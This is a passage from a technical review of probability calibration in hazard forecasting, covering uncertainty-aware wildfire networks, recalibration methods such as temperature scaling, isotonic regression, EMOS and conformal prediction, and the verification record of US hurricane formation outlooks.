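With w = 2 and q = 0.30, this is 0.46. Larger fires have larger weights, so the output mixes the chance of a fire with its likely size. That could suit a general danger rating, but it isn't the probability that the cost-loss rule calls for.

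The paper illustrates the maps with two fires. On 2 August 2021, the map showed high danger and low uncertainty on the Greek island of Evia, where a fire burned about 50,000 hectares. On 14 July 2022, it showed fairly low danger but high uncertainty near Madrid, where a fire burned 868 hectares. A fire started in both places, so these examples can't show how often the network made similar forecasts without a fire following.

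### What a discard test measures

Kondylatos and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty estimates identify the forecasts most likely to be wrong. In a discard test, the evaluator removes cases in batches, starting with the most uncertain, and recalculates the average error after each batch. If the estimates are useful, the error should fall.

The average loss fell for all the methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty when the researchers removed the most uncertain cases. Removing the most uncertain 20% reduced the loss by 0.33 for Bayes by Backpropagation with label noise, 0.31 for the deep ensemble with noise and 0.26 for Monte Carlo dropout with noise. The Bayes by Backpropagation network had an F1 score of 0.785 on all cases. Its score rose by about 7.5 points with 20% of cases removed, and reached 0.936 with 60% removed. For the plain network with label noise, the loss fell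 at first but then rose slightly as more cases were removed.

This tests how well a forecaster ranks cases by uncertainty, not calibration. A forecaster can rank cases well while giving the wrong probability for all of them. Ben, who overstated the chance of damaging wind every day, would pass. If the evaluator measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), the variance of an outcome with probability p, Ben's 200 forecasts of 0.60 are his most uncertain, and removing them improves his Brier score from 0.106 to 0.058. Cora's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and removing her 200 most uncertain days improves her score from 0.080 to 0.048. Ben's score improves more because his largest errors were on the days removed.

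Discarding uncertain forecasts is also of limited use to a fire agency. Kondylatos and colleagues found that the share of fires among the remaining cases fell as they discarded more, because the networks were less certain about fires than about non-fires. They warn that excluding uncertain cases could lead to missed fires, and they recommend combining the forecasts with other information. Someone responsible for a discarded cell still needs a probability to decide whether to send a crew there.

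### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty differ

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty could help researchers decide whether to collect more data, but in this study the two estimates mostly rose and fell together. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when both estimates rank the cases in the same order, was 0.91 for Bayes by Backpropagation, 0.77 for the deep ensemble and 0.74 for Monte Carlo dropout.

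The paper argues that the two sources of uncertainty are more distinct in difficult cases. Among the quarter of cases with the highest total uncertainty, the correlation between the two was −0.56 for Bayes by Backpropagation and −0.64 for the deep ensemble. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks learned to tell the two sources apart. The text says the researchers removed the most uncertain cases, but the table's labels and the paper's conclusion imply that they kept them.

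Choosing only cases with high total uncertainty could also produce a negative correlation, even if neither estimate measured what it is named for. The total is the sum of the two estimates and can't exceed 0.25, the largest possible variance of a number between 0 and 1. The chosen cases therefore have a narrow range of totals, so those with more of one kind of uncertainty tend to have less of the other. For Monte Carlo dropout, the correlation among these cases was still positive, at 0.38.

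The aleatoric estimate measures how much the added noise moves the probability, which is different from how random the event is. A network that gave a probability of 0.5 with no noise would have zero aleatoric uncertainty, even though a yes-or-no event is hardest to predict at that probability. McAfee and Barnes instead use the average entropy of the members' forecasts, which is highest when every outcome is equally likely.

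For forecasts from one to ten days ahead, Kondylatos and colleagues found that aleatoric uncertainty rose with lead time while epistemic uncertainty stayed about the same. They gave no ECE for the longer lead times, so their results don't show whether the probabilities stayed calibrated.

### Studies of fire spread

Fire-spread models start from an active fire and predict which cells will burn the next day. *Modular Deep Learning Mechanisms for Auditable Next-Day Wildfire Spread Prediction* (Esparza, Ayanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested five network designs and several ensembles on US satellite data. Their test set had 1,689 maps, each covering 64 km by 64 km. The table shows three plain networks and the average of their probabilities.

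| Forecast | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| CAFIM-CNN | 0.0230 | 0.01295 |
| MK-UNet | 0.0295 | 0.01519 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.0297 | 0.01524 |
| Average of the three | 0.0272 | 0.01340 |

The ensemble's Brier score was clearly better than the members' average of 0.01446, as the formula guarantees. But its ECE was almost the same as their average of 0.0274, and CAFIM-CNN alone was better than the ensemble on both measures. The other three ensembles had ECEs between 0.0271 and 0.0310. One of them, which combined versions of the same three designs with extra components, had a higher ECE than any of its members.

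A shared tendency to forecast too high would explain this, because averaging several networks would not remove it. Fire covers about 1% of the cells in the dataset. If the same is true of the test maps, forecasts that are too low can contribute at most 0.010 to the ECE, because they can't fall short by more than the observed frequency. The rest must come from forecasts that are too high. If the forecasts were too high in every bin, CAFIM-CNN's average forecast was about 3.3%, more than three times the observed frequency.

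The Brier scores suggest the same, because a forecast of zero everywhere would score 0.010 at a base rate of 1%, better than all the networks and ensembles. Esparza and colleagues point out that readers would need such reference values to interpret the scores, and say the results don't establish calibration in future fires.

An earlier fire-spread study shows how easily a ranking of methods can lead to a claim of good calibration. *Spatial Uncertainty Quantification in Wildfire Forecasting for Climate-Resilient Emergency Planning* (Chakravarty, 2025) compared three methods on fires in the western United States from 2018 to 2021. Like the Mediterranean study, it trained with a weighted loss.

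| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.536 | 0.294 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.525 | 0.283 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.512 | 0.265 |

Chakravarty concludes that deep ensembles have the strongest calibration of the three. But the deep ensemble's ECE of 0.512 means that its forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by an average of 51 percentage points. Forecasting 0.5 for every cell would give a Brier score of 0.25, better than any of the three models. Miscalibration contributes at least the square of the ECE to the Brier score. For the deep ensemble, that is 0.262 out of 0.265, or nearly the whole score. This is most likely because the networks gave probabilities of around one half to cells that hardly ever burned.

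*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Wildfire Spread Prediction* (Funk, 2026) cites this study as finding deep ensembles "well-calibrated" on the dataset. Funk's own experiment used the same dataset and tested each year from 2018 to 2021 with networks trained on other years. It compared an ensemble of three networks with a single "student" network that has an extra output trained to reproduce the ensemble's uncertainty.

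Funk scored the forecasts only in a Fire-Centered Evaluation Region, which contains the cells that burned and those within a set distance of them. The aim was to keep large areas of easy background from dominating the results. With that distance set to about 1.4 km, the average Brier score was 0.161 for the ensemble and 0.163 for the student.

The student's fire probabilities came from an ordinary network that Funk left unchanged, so the study in effect compares an ensemble with one plain network. Averaging three networks improved the Brier score by only about 1%. The Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration, and the study gives no ECE or reliability diagram, so the similar scores alone don't establish Funk's claim that the student kept the ensemble's calibration.

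The student's uncertainty was a better indicator of which cells the forecast would get wrong, scoring 0.629 against the ensemble's 0.558 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can therefore have a more useful uncertainty map without having better probabilities.

The evaluation region is flawed for testing calibration because its shape depends on where the fire went. Suppose a fire is equally likely to spread north or south, and a perfect forecast gives both sides 50%. If the fire spreads north, the region includes most of the northern cells but only the nearest southern ones. Far more than half of the 50% forecasts inside the region will come true, so the perfect forecast will look too low. Drawing the region around the previous day's fire would still focus the test on the boundary, without selecting cases by their outcome.

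### Drought detection and rare classes of fire

*Calibration and uncertainty quantification for deep learning-based drought detection* (2025), a study of European droughts, treated calibration and uncertainty estimation separately. It used a dedicated calibration method to reduce overconfidence and the effects of shifts in the data, and reached an ECE of 0.0031. Averaging an ensemble raised precision from 72.27% to 74.06%, and rejecting the most uncertain 20% of negative cases raised it to 76.59%. The low ECE therefore comes from the calibration method and doesn't show that an uncertainty-aware network is calibrated without one.

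For the most severe events, a lack of data can be a bigger obstacle than the choice of method. Caron, Noura and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-value forest fire prediction*, trained networks to sort days in each French department into five classes, from no fire to extreme fire activity. They compared ways of scoring the networks during training, some of which penalise a forecast more the further it is from the correct class, but did not compare uncertainty-aware methods.

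Their calibration plots cover three of these training scores. With all three, the probabilities for days without fire were fairly well calibrated, but those for the top three classes were not. With two of the scores, the networks generally underestimated the probabilities of these classes. With the third, some forecasts were also too low, as events forecast at 40% to 50% happened almost every time, although Caron and colleagues call this extreme overconfidence.

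The test year, 2023, had only 12 cases in the top class, so the plots would look erratic even for perfect forecasts. If four independent forecasts of 45% fell in one bin, there would be a 4% chance that all four events happened, and several such bins would make a striking point quite likely. The data can't show whether a probability of extreme fire activity is right to within a factor of two. An uncertainty-aware network might express more doubt about this class, but 12 cases would be too few to check whether it expressed the right amount. (The paper gives the validation years as 2022 to 2024, which would include the test year. If that is not a misprint, the test was not fully independent.)

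### New conditions and simple recalibration

The best argument for ensembles is that their forecasts can become more cautious in conditions unlike those in the training data. Networks that give similar probabilities for familiar weather may give different ones for a new kind of heatwave, and averaging them makes the forecast less extreme. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it applies the same correction everywhere. But networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, so they may agree and still be wrong.

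McAfee and Barnes cite a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, among other work, as evidence that deep ensembles usually outperform the simpler kinds of Bayesian neural network, which include Bayes by Backpropagation. The success of Bayes by Backpropagation in the Mediterranean study departs from these earlier results, which makes that study's lack of repeated runs more important.

McAfee and Barnes tested ensembles of 100 networks on El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather worldwide. They trained the networks on climate model simulations of 1850 to 1949 and tested them on simulations of a warmer climate, up to 2098. The networks forecast, up to 24 months ahead, which of four classes the ocean's state would fall into.

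As the simulated climate changed, the networks' errors and disagreement both grew, so disagreement was a useful warning that conditions had moved away from the training data. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty became less reliable. The ensemble's advantage over a typical member also grew, but this is not separate evidence, because the improvement in the Brier score always equals the disagreement.

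An ensemble with a lower overall error may still give poorly calibrated probabilities, and a single network may be just as well calibrated after simple recalibration. Finding out whether the ensemble is better calibrated requires comparing the two directly on data from new places or years.

The Mediterranean study had the data for such a comparison between years. Its plain network was overconfident in every bin of the reliability diagram, which is the kind of error that temperature scaling handles best. The researchers could have fitted the correction on the tuning year, 2020, and tested it on 2021 and 2022 with almost no extra work. If the Bayesian network had still been better calibrated than the corrected plain network over several training runs, that would have shown a real advantage. A stricter test would also leave one country out of both training and recalibration, because all the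 fire studies above trained and tested their networks in the same regions.

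## Correcting miscalibrated probabilities

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies without changing the model itself. It needs only an archive of past forecasts and outcomes. The methods differ mainly in how many parameters they estimate from that archive, and therefore in how many events the archive must contain.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling estimates one number, the temperature T. If z is the log-odds of the original forecast and σ is the sigmoid function, the corrected probability is

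q = σ(z/T)

A forecast of 0.90 has odds of 9 and log-odds of 2.20. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 1.5 gives 1.46, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81. The same calculation changes 0.10 to 0.19. Temperatures above 1 move forecasts towards 0.5 and temperatures below 1 move them away from it, while a forecast of exactly 0.5 stays the same. The analyst picks the temperature that gives the best logarithmic score on cases the model did not train on.

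Guo and colleagues made the method popular. For one large image network, it reduced the top-label ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. On their only two-class dataset, a set of film reviews, it reduced the ECE from 6.6% to 1.8%. They knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to the statistician David Cox's 1958 test of yes-or-no forecasts. That test estimates 1/T, the calibration slope with the intercept fixed at zero.

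Temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 pulls forecasts towards 0.5, which is a serious weakness for rare hazards. A temperature of 1.5 turns a forecast of 1 in 1,000 into about 1 in 100, and 1 in a million into 1 in 10,000. A fire model trained on a balanced sample therefore needs its temperature fitted on a balanced sample too, before the prior-shift correction.

Temperature scaling can also fail when it is fitted to a quiet season. Mattei and Loureiro show that if every case in the fitting data falls on the right side of 0.5, the best temperature T is zero, which turns every probability into 0 or 1. A record with no floods and no forecast above 0.5 meets that condition, so any later forecast below 0.5 would be changed to zero. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this, but then the method can't correct underconfident forecasts.

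*Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) fits the temperature only to cases near the possible decision boundaries. The paper concerns medical images, but the idea also suits hazard forecasts, where most decisions depend on low probabilities.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds a second number, so it can change the general level of the forecasts as well as their spread:

q = σ(az + b)

With b = 0, this is temperature scaling. With a = 1, it multiplies all the odds by the same factor, as the prior-shift correction does, but the factor is estimated from observed outcomes instead of calculated from known sampling rates.

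Some software applies the formula to the probability p instead of its log-odds z. *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of recalibration methods, calls the log-odds the more natural choice. The difference is large for rare events, because forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million are almost equal as probabilities and would get almost the same correction if the formula used p.

The precision of the estimated general level depends on the number of events in the fitting data. If events are rare and independent, and a is fixed at 1, the logarithm of the estimated factor has a standard error of about 1/√E, where E is the number of events. The 95% margin of error is a factor of 1.2 in either direction with 100 events, 1.5 with 25, and 2.4 with 5.

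Platt scaling fits a straight line on log-odds axes, so it most often fails when the needed correction has a different shape. Any correction it makes changes every probability between 0 and 1 except at most one. If only the 1% forecasts are wrong, correcting them makes nearly all the others worse.

### Isotonic regression

To recalibrate forecasts with isotonic regression, the analyst uses the CORP curve from the reliability diagram as a lookup table. Of all the functions f that never fall as the forecast p rises, this curve is the one that minimises

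Σ (f(p) − y)²

over all the cases, where y is the outcome.

The table shows all three methods fitted to the record of 400 flash-flood forecasts.

| Forecast | Observed frequency | Temperature scaling (T = 1.08) | Platt scaling (a = 0.75, b = −0.50) | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.05 |
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.06 |
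| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Temperature scaling can only raise low forecasts, so it raises the forecasts of 8% and 15%, which were already too high. Platt scaling does better on low forecasts but reduces a forecast of 50% to 38%. Only isotonic regression raises the 1% forecasts above 2%, which would lead a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.02 to buy protection on those days.

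Isotonic regression looks best here partly because it also fits the chance variation in the record. The 4% comes from four floods in 100 cases, and another 100 cases might have had one or seven. In Guo and colleagues' tests, isotonic regression reduced the large image network's ECE only to 5.0%, compared with 1.3% for temperature scaling, even though both methods were fitted to 5,000 images. The two methods performed about equally on the film reviews.

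The CORP curve can correct the lowest forecasts to a probability of zero, which is the most dangerous error for hazards. An analyst can avoid this by setting a minimum probability, such as the upper 95% confidence limit, which is about 3/n when none of n independent cases had an event.

Weather services also use simpler lookup tables. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) describes one in an operational configuration of IMPROVER, a system for correcting weather forecasts. For each threshold, such as a given amount of rain, the system sorts the previous 30 days of forecasts into seven probability bins and compares the average forecast with the observed frequency in each. It does this separately for each lead time but pools all map cells. Pooling provides plenty of cases of ordinary rain, but errors in different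 regions can cancel out, and a month may contain no rare storms.

### EMOS for ensembles

The methods so far correct a probability that already exists. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), also called non-homogeneous Gaussian regression, instead corrects the forecast of a quantity such as temperature, and then calculates the probability from it. In its basic form, the corrected forecast is a normal distribution with

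- mean = a + b × (ensemble mean)
- variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

The analyst chooses the four coefficients that give the best CRPS on recent forecasts. The first two correct a forecast that is too warm or too cold. The other two correct the spread and keep it wider on days when the ensemble members disagree more.

Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. A temperature above 35 °C is more than two standard deviations above the mean, so a normal distribution gives it a probability of 2.3%. Suppose also that past forecasts were too narrow and half a degree too cool, and the fit gives a = 0.5, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 1.25. The corrected mean is 33.5 °C and the corrected standard deviation is √2.25 = 1.5 °C. The 35 °C threshold is then one standard deviation above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is 16%.

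EMOS is fitted to every day's temperature, so it needs fewer days of data than a method fitted only to days above 35 °C. But this also makes its probabilities of extremes depend on the distribution's assumed shape far from most of the temperatures it was fitted to. In Wessel and colleagues' study, an ensemble forecast too few heat records before correction with EMOS and 39% too many afterward.

EMOS has a good record for ordinary weather. *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Lakatos, 2025) tested it on operational ECMWF wind forecasts at two resolutions and on mixtures of the two. Every corrected version was better calibrated than the raw ensemble, and the correction removed much of the difference between the configurations.

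### European fire-weather forecasts

Bohlmann and Laine (2024), in *Statistical calibration of probabilistic medium-range Fire Weather Index forecasts in Europe*, applied EMOS to the Fire Weather Index, a fire hazard rating, which they calculated from archived 50-member operational ECMWF ensembles for 2021 to 2023. Because the index can't be negative, they used a normal distribution cut off at zero. For each day, lead time and region (northern Europe, central Europe or the European Mediterranean), they fitted new coefficients to the previous 30 days, pooling all the map cells in the region.

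From May to October, the correction improved the CRPS in all three regions up to 84 hours ahead. After that, the results diverged.

| Region | Effect of the correction at longer lead times |
|---|---|
| Northern Europe | Made forecasts worse after 132 hours |
| Central Europe | Made forecasts worse after 204 hours |
| Mediterranean | Still helped, but by almost nothing after 276 hours |

The raw forecasts were too low at every lead time. The correction removed almost all of this bias in the Mediterranean but left the forecasts slightly too high elsewhere. It also brought the ensemble's spread closer to its typical error, but the spread remained too small, so the forecasts were still overconfident. The correction worked poorly for index values below 10, which are common in the north and matter least for fire danger.

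The test's "truth" was the index calculated from ECMWF's own high-resolution forecast for the next few hours. Bohlmann and Laine compared it with data from 682 weather stations and found that it tends to be too low for values above 6. Forecasts corrected to match it will also tend to be too low in that range, which is the one that matters to fire services. The study also gives no reliability diagram for the probability of exceeding a danger level, and the index describes the weather rather than the chance of a fire.

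*Probabilistic fire danger forecasting* (2021) used several statistical methods to correct ensemble fire forecasts 8 to 14 days ahead over the contiguous United States. *Comparative Analysis of Ensemble and Deterministic Models for Fire Weather Index* (2025) covered the step before correction, evaluating three ensembles and one deterministic forecast up to 15 days ahead in British Columbia and Alberta. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) presents a machine-learning alternative to EMOS that combines the ensemble with recent observations and the normal climate for the date. It outputs corrected probabilities for ranges such as the wettest fifth of outcomes.

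### Why the fit needs separate data

A network that has memorised its training cases gets nearly all of them right, so a temperature fitted to those cases would preserve or increase its overconfidence. The temperature therefore needs to be fitted to cases left out of training, then tested on a further set.

Guo and colleagues assume that all these sets come from the same distribution, which a random split of images roughly achieves. For a hazard map, the sets should come from different years, as when training and testing the model itself, so that cells from one heatwave don't end up in more than one set. An analyst can fit the correction on all years up to 2020 and test it on 2021, then fit it on all years up to 2021 and test it on 2022, and so on. A service would use the correction in the same way. If the forecasts will cover new regions, the analyst should hold out whole regions too.

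### When the climate, the model or the record changes

A correction is fitted to a model's past errors, so it fails when those errors change. A warmer climate does not necessarily change them. If large fires become more common only because there are more hot, dry days, and the model already gives such days the right probability, the correction still holds. But if fires increase for a reason the model has no data on, such as dying forests, the corrected forecasts will be too low until someone refits the correction.

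Changes to the forecasting model can have the same effect. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) examines a heatwave warning service used in Australia, which corrected its temperatures using average differences from 2015 and 2016. The resolution of the forecasts that guide the service doubled in August 2020, but nobody updated the correction. The paper lists this outdated correction among the possible causes of the service's biases. It also found that the errors were larger for severe heatwaves, a pattern that a fixed adjustment can't correct.

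A new observing system can make a good correction look bad. Suppose satellites used to record 70% of fires and now record 90%. Forecasts fitted to the old record will be about 22% below the new recorded frequency, even though the number of fires has not changed.

Refitting the correction every day on a recent window handles gradual changes, but a short window contains few events. Bohlmann and Laine tried windows of 15 to 40 days and found little difference for large regions, because each day provides an index value in every cell. There is much less data for correcting a yes-or-no fire forecast, since the whole Mesogeos region averages about 42 large fires per 30 days, and most occur in summer. When a service replaces its model, it is better to rerun the new model on past years and fit the correction before the switch.

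### Online conformal prediction

Online conformal prediction adjusts forecast intervals after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the approach and tested it on stock-market volatility, and Asch and colleagues applied a version to three AI weather models. For a 90% interval, it works as follows:

1. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ensemble.
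2. Move both outwards by a padding c, which may be negative.
3. When the outcome arrives, increase c by 0.9 of a step if it fell outside the interval, and reduce c by 0.1 of a step if it fell inside.

One miss therefore cancels nine hits. Suppose there are m misses in N forecasts, and the step size is η. The padding has changed in total by

0.9ηm − 0.1η(N − m) = η(m − 0.1N)

Dividing by ηN and rearranging gives

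miss rate = 0.1 + (change in padding)/(ηN)

The last term shrinks as N grows if the padding stays bounded, which it does when the temperature always stays within some range. Once the padding is larger than that range, the interval contains every possible temperature, so there are no misses and the padding shrinks. If the padding becomes so negative that the interval is empty, every forecast counts as a miss and the padding grows. For daily forecasts five days ahead, outcomes arrive late, so the padding can overshoot by about five steps at most. The miss rate therefore approaches 10% no matter how poor the model is or how the climate changes.

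Asch and colleagues ran the procedure separately for each cell, variable and lead time from 2022 to 2024. They set the padding to a percentile of the previous year's errors, raising that percentile by 0.9 percentage points after a miss and lowering it by 0.1 after a hit. Adjusting a percentile instead of a number of degrees let them use one step size everywhere.

Before the correction, coverage five days ahead was below the 90% target in most cases. Afterwards, the global average was almost exactly 90%. The method also reached other target levels and worked for lead times from 1 to 15 days. Coverage improved greatly for GenCast's temperatures over the Andes and India, and for NeuralGCM's precipitation over the Sahara. It stayed too high for NeuralGCM's precipitation over Antarctica, where the interval often contained only zero, as did the outcome, so the interval could not be narrowed. The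 CRPS hardly changed, so the better coverage did not come from needlessly wide intervals.

Asch and colleagues report that coverage came within 0.1 percentage points of the target after about a month, much closer than the guarantee requires. This figure must be an average over many cells, because 30 forecasts for one cell can give coverage only in steps of 3.3 points. With the step size Asch and colleagues used, Gibbs and Candès' bound allows a gap of about 8 points after three years of daily forecasts. For AIFS-ENS, which was run only twice a week, it allows about 29 points.

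### The comparison with EMOS

Asch and colleagues also corrected the same forecasts with EMOS. It generally improved coverage, but conformal prediction came closer to the target.

The comparison favours conformal prediction in two ways. It measures coverage, which conformal prediction adjusts directly, while EMOS optimises the CRPS. Conformal prediction also used a year of past errors, while EMOS used only the last 30 days. For NeuralGCM, which was run every three days, that gave EMOS about ten forecasts per cell, very few for estimating four or more coefficients. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned EMOS or a newer method might do better, though without a guarantee. Their results make conformal prediction a good choice for correcting intervals with little tuning, but they don't show that it gives better probabilities of hazardous events.

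### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not apply to any single day. Intervals that included every possible temperature on nine days and were empty on the tenth would have 90% coverage but be useless. Real intervals are better than this, but Mariya points out that errors in neighbouring cells are related, so a 90% interval can cover noticeably fewer cells on some days and more on others. At long lead times, the feedback is also days old, so the padding may still reflect last week's weather when a heatwave begins.

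Nor does it cover extreme events as a class. Suppose severe heat is forecast on 5% of days. Coverage of 50% on those days and 92.1% on the rest averages 90%. Asch and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold for extremes. In their results, coverage of observed extremes improved but stayed below the target, and for extreme precipitation the improvement was marginal. (Some shortfall is unavoidable when an evaluator selects days by their outcome.)

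The guarantee also doesn't give the probability of a specific event, such as the temperature exceeding 35 °C when the 90% interval runs from 22 °C to 34 °C. Even the chance of exceeding 34 °C is uncertain, because the method adds the same padding at both ends. It could be 5% if the misses are split evenly between the two sides, or 10% if they are all on the hot side. Correcting each end separately would help, but Asch and colleagues leave that for future work.

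For yes-or-no events, coverage is even less informative. If fires occur in 0.1% of cases, a forecaster who always predicts "no fire" covers 99.9% of outcomes.

### Conformal risk control for evacuation maps

Conformal risk control chooses a warning threshold that limits an average loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any loss that can only fall as the warning area grows, such as the share of a fire that a map misses. To keep the expected share below 5%, the analyst finds the highest probability threshold for which

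(sum of the missed shares in n past fires + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.05

The added 1 counts the next fire as entirely missed. With 99 past fires, the missed shares can add up to at most 4, an average of about 4% per fire. With fewer than 19 past fires, the analyst has to flag the entire map.

The bound holds if the past fires and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would be equally likely. It doesn't require calibrated probabilities or produce them. A poor model has to flag a larger area to meet the same bound.

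*Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (Dayan, 2026) tested conformal risk control on three research models that predict where US fires will burn the next day. The target was to miss at most 5% of burning pixels.

| Model | Burning pixels missed at a threshold of 0.5 | Burning pixels missed with risk control | Share of map flagged with risk control |
|---|---|---|---|
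| LightGBM (decision trees) | 92.8% | 5.9% | 62.6% |
| U-Net | 61.0% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| ResGNN-UNet | 28.5% | 5.2% | 15.1% |

All three models missed slightly more than 5%, although Dayan describes coverage of at least 95% as guaranteed. The bound limits an expected value, so one test set can exceed it by chance. But Dayan also broke the assumption behind the bound by pooling the pixels from all the maps and treating each as a separate case, although pixels in one fire burn or survive together. Applying the method to whole maps, as Dayan suggests for future work, would fix this. The random split of the maps is also an easier test than a new fire season would be.

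The 5% also applies to all fires pooled together, so missing a small fire completely adds little to the total if the map captures most of a large one. In one of Dayan's examples, the map captured only 83% of a fire at the chosen threshold. An evacuation planner can't read the bound as a 95% chance that a place outside the flagged area is safe.

Dayan also tried a version with three zones: safe, monitor and evacuate. The safe zone was empty for every model. The method lowered the zone's upper boundary by about 0.02 to allow for a 10% change in how common fire is. Because burning pixels are rare, the boundary started no higher than about 0.02, so it fell to zero and no probability could be below it. Between 85% and 96% of pixels went into the monitor zone. The reported coverage of fires was 100% only because this version never classified any pixel as safe.

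A formula set the size of the reduction by taking the larger of two terms, one for missed fires and one for false alarms. Almost all pixels are fire-free, so the false-alarm term determined the result. Dayan puts burning pixels at about 5%, but the values in the paper's results imply only about 1.3%. Dayan proposes setting the two boundaries separately, using burning pixels for one and unburned pixels for the other.

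### Choosing a repair

The reliability diagram, preferably on log-odds axes, is the best guide to which method to use.

| Pattern | Repair |
|---|---|
| Curve parallel to the diagonal on log-odds axes | Prior-shift correction if the sampling rates are known, otherwise Platt scaling with a = 1 |
| Too extreme or too cautious on both sides of 0.5, with the right average | Temperature scaling |
| Wrong average and wrong slope | Platt scaling |
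| Rising curve with bends, and hundreds of independent events | Isotonic regression with a floor above zero |
| Ensemble with a bias or the wrong spread | EMOS |
| Intervals with the wrong coverage, or coverage that drifts | Online conformal prediction |
| Good overall, but too high in some regions and too low in others | A separate b for each region, kept close to the shared value where events are few |
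| Nearly flat curve | None. Publish the base rate |
| Curve that falls as the forecast rises | Find the cause and retrain the model |

If the points differ from the diagonal by no more than chance would produce, it is usually best to leave the forecasts alone. Guo and colleagues' network already had an ECE of only 0.85% on a set of news articles, and temperature scaling raised it to 0.91% and isotonic regression to 1.15%.

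A forecaster should withhold probabilities when there are too few events to calibrate them, or when the model or sensors have changed and nobody has rerun the forecasts on past dates. With five independent events, for example, a corrected probability of 2% could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%, so a user whose cost-loss ratio is 0.02 can't tell whether to act. The forecaster can still publish danger classes if the forecasts have ranked cases well in tests, and can state how many events followed each class in the past.

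## How storm and hurricane probabilities have held up in use

In the United States, forecasters at two national centres use their judgement, guided by models, to set the public probabilities for hurricane formation and severe thunderstorms. The published record is good enough to test the hurricane formation probabilities. The 2-day probabilities show no consistent bias across seasons, but the 7-day probabilities have probably been too low. Probabilities of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind are harder to check because the record of outcomes depends on which storms people report.

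### Forecasts that a storm will form

The US National Hurricane Center issues a Tropical Weather Outlook every six hours during hurricane season. For each area of disturbed weather in the Atlantic or eastern Pacific, a forecaster states the probability that it will become a tropical cyclone, the family of storms that includes hurricanes. The forecaster gives one probability for the next 2 days and another for the next 7, both in steps of 10 percentage points. Before 2023, the longer period was 5 days. After the season, the centre compares these probabilities with its final record of when each storm formed.

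*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 664 Atlantic and 721 eastern Pacific forecasts. It describes the 2-day probabilities as generally well calibrated in both basins, though those between 70% and 90% were slightly low in the Atlantic. The 7-day probabilities were too low between 10% and 30% in the Atlantic and between 10% and 80% in the eastern Pacific.

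The 2025 report gives these results only in words and diagrams. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) also gives the number of forecasts at each probability, so readers can check the results independently. The table shows how often a tropical cyclone formed, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Stated probability | Atlantic, 2-day | Eastern Pacific, 2-day | Atlantic, 7-day | Eastern Pacific, 7-day |
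|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% (466) | 1% (330) | 0% (27) | 6% (18) |
| 10% | 6% (195) | 8% (109) | 18% (272) | 18% (160) |
| 20% | 17% (78) | 26% (69) | 28% (169) | 42% (119) |
| 30% | 26% (58) | 25% (52) | 32% (120) | 46% (114) |
| 40% | 36% (42) | 50% (22) | 62% (112) | 54% (63) |
| 50% | 45% (31) | 53% (17) | 60% (70) | 58% (38) |
| 60% | 56% (18) | 55% (11) | 71% (49) | 71% (34) |
| 70% | 100% (12) | 74% (27) | 75% (40) | 66% (35) |
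| 80% | 89% (19) | 85% (13) | 95% (38) | 68% (38) |
| 90% | 100% (14) | 87% (15) | 100% (36) | 93% (46) |
| 100% | 100% (3) | no forecasts | 100% (3) | no forecasts |

### 1,601 forecasts but only 32 storms

The two basins had 1,601 forecasts for each period in 2024, but many were repeated forecasts for the same disturbance. Multiplying each observed 2-day frequency in the Atlantic by its number of forecasts shows that a cyclone formed within two days of about 144 forecasts. The centre issues eight outlooks in 48 hours, so the 18 tropical cyclones that formed in the Atlantic account for all 144. The eastern Pacific had 14 storms and about 113 such forecasts, which is also about eight per storm.

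Extreme values in the table are weaker evidence of miscalibration if several forecasts were for the same disturbance. For example, all 12 of the Atlantic 2-day forecasts of 70% came true. If they were calibrated and independent, the chance of that would be 1.4%. If they came from only five disturbances, it would be about 17%.

The same caution applies to the wider group of forecasts from 70% to 90%. These 45 forecasts add up to 36 expected formations, and 43 came true. The difference is 2.6 standard errors if the forecasts were independent, but only about 1.7 after accounting for the 43 successes coming from at most 18 storms. The 2025 report found the same bias in the same range, which makes the bias more believable.

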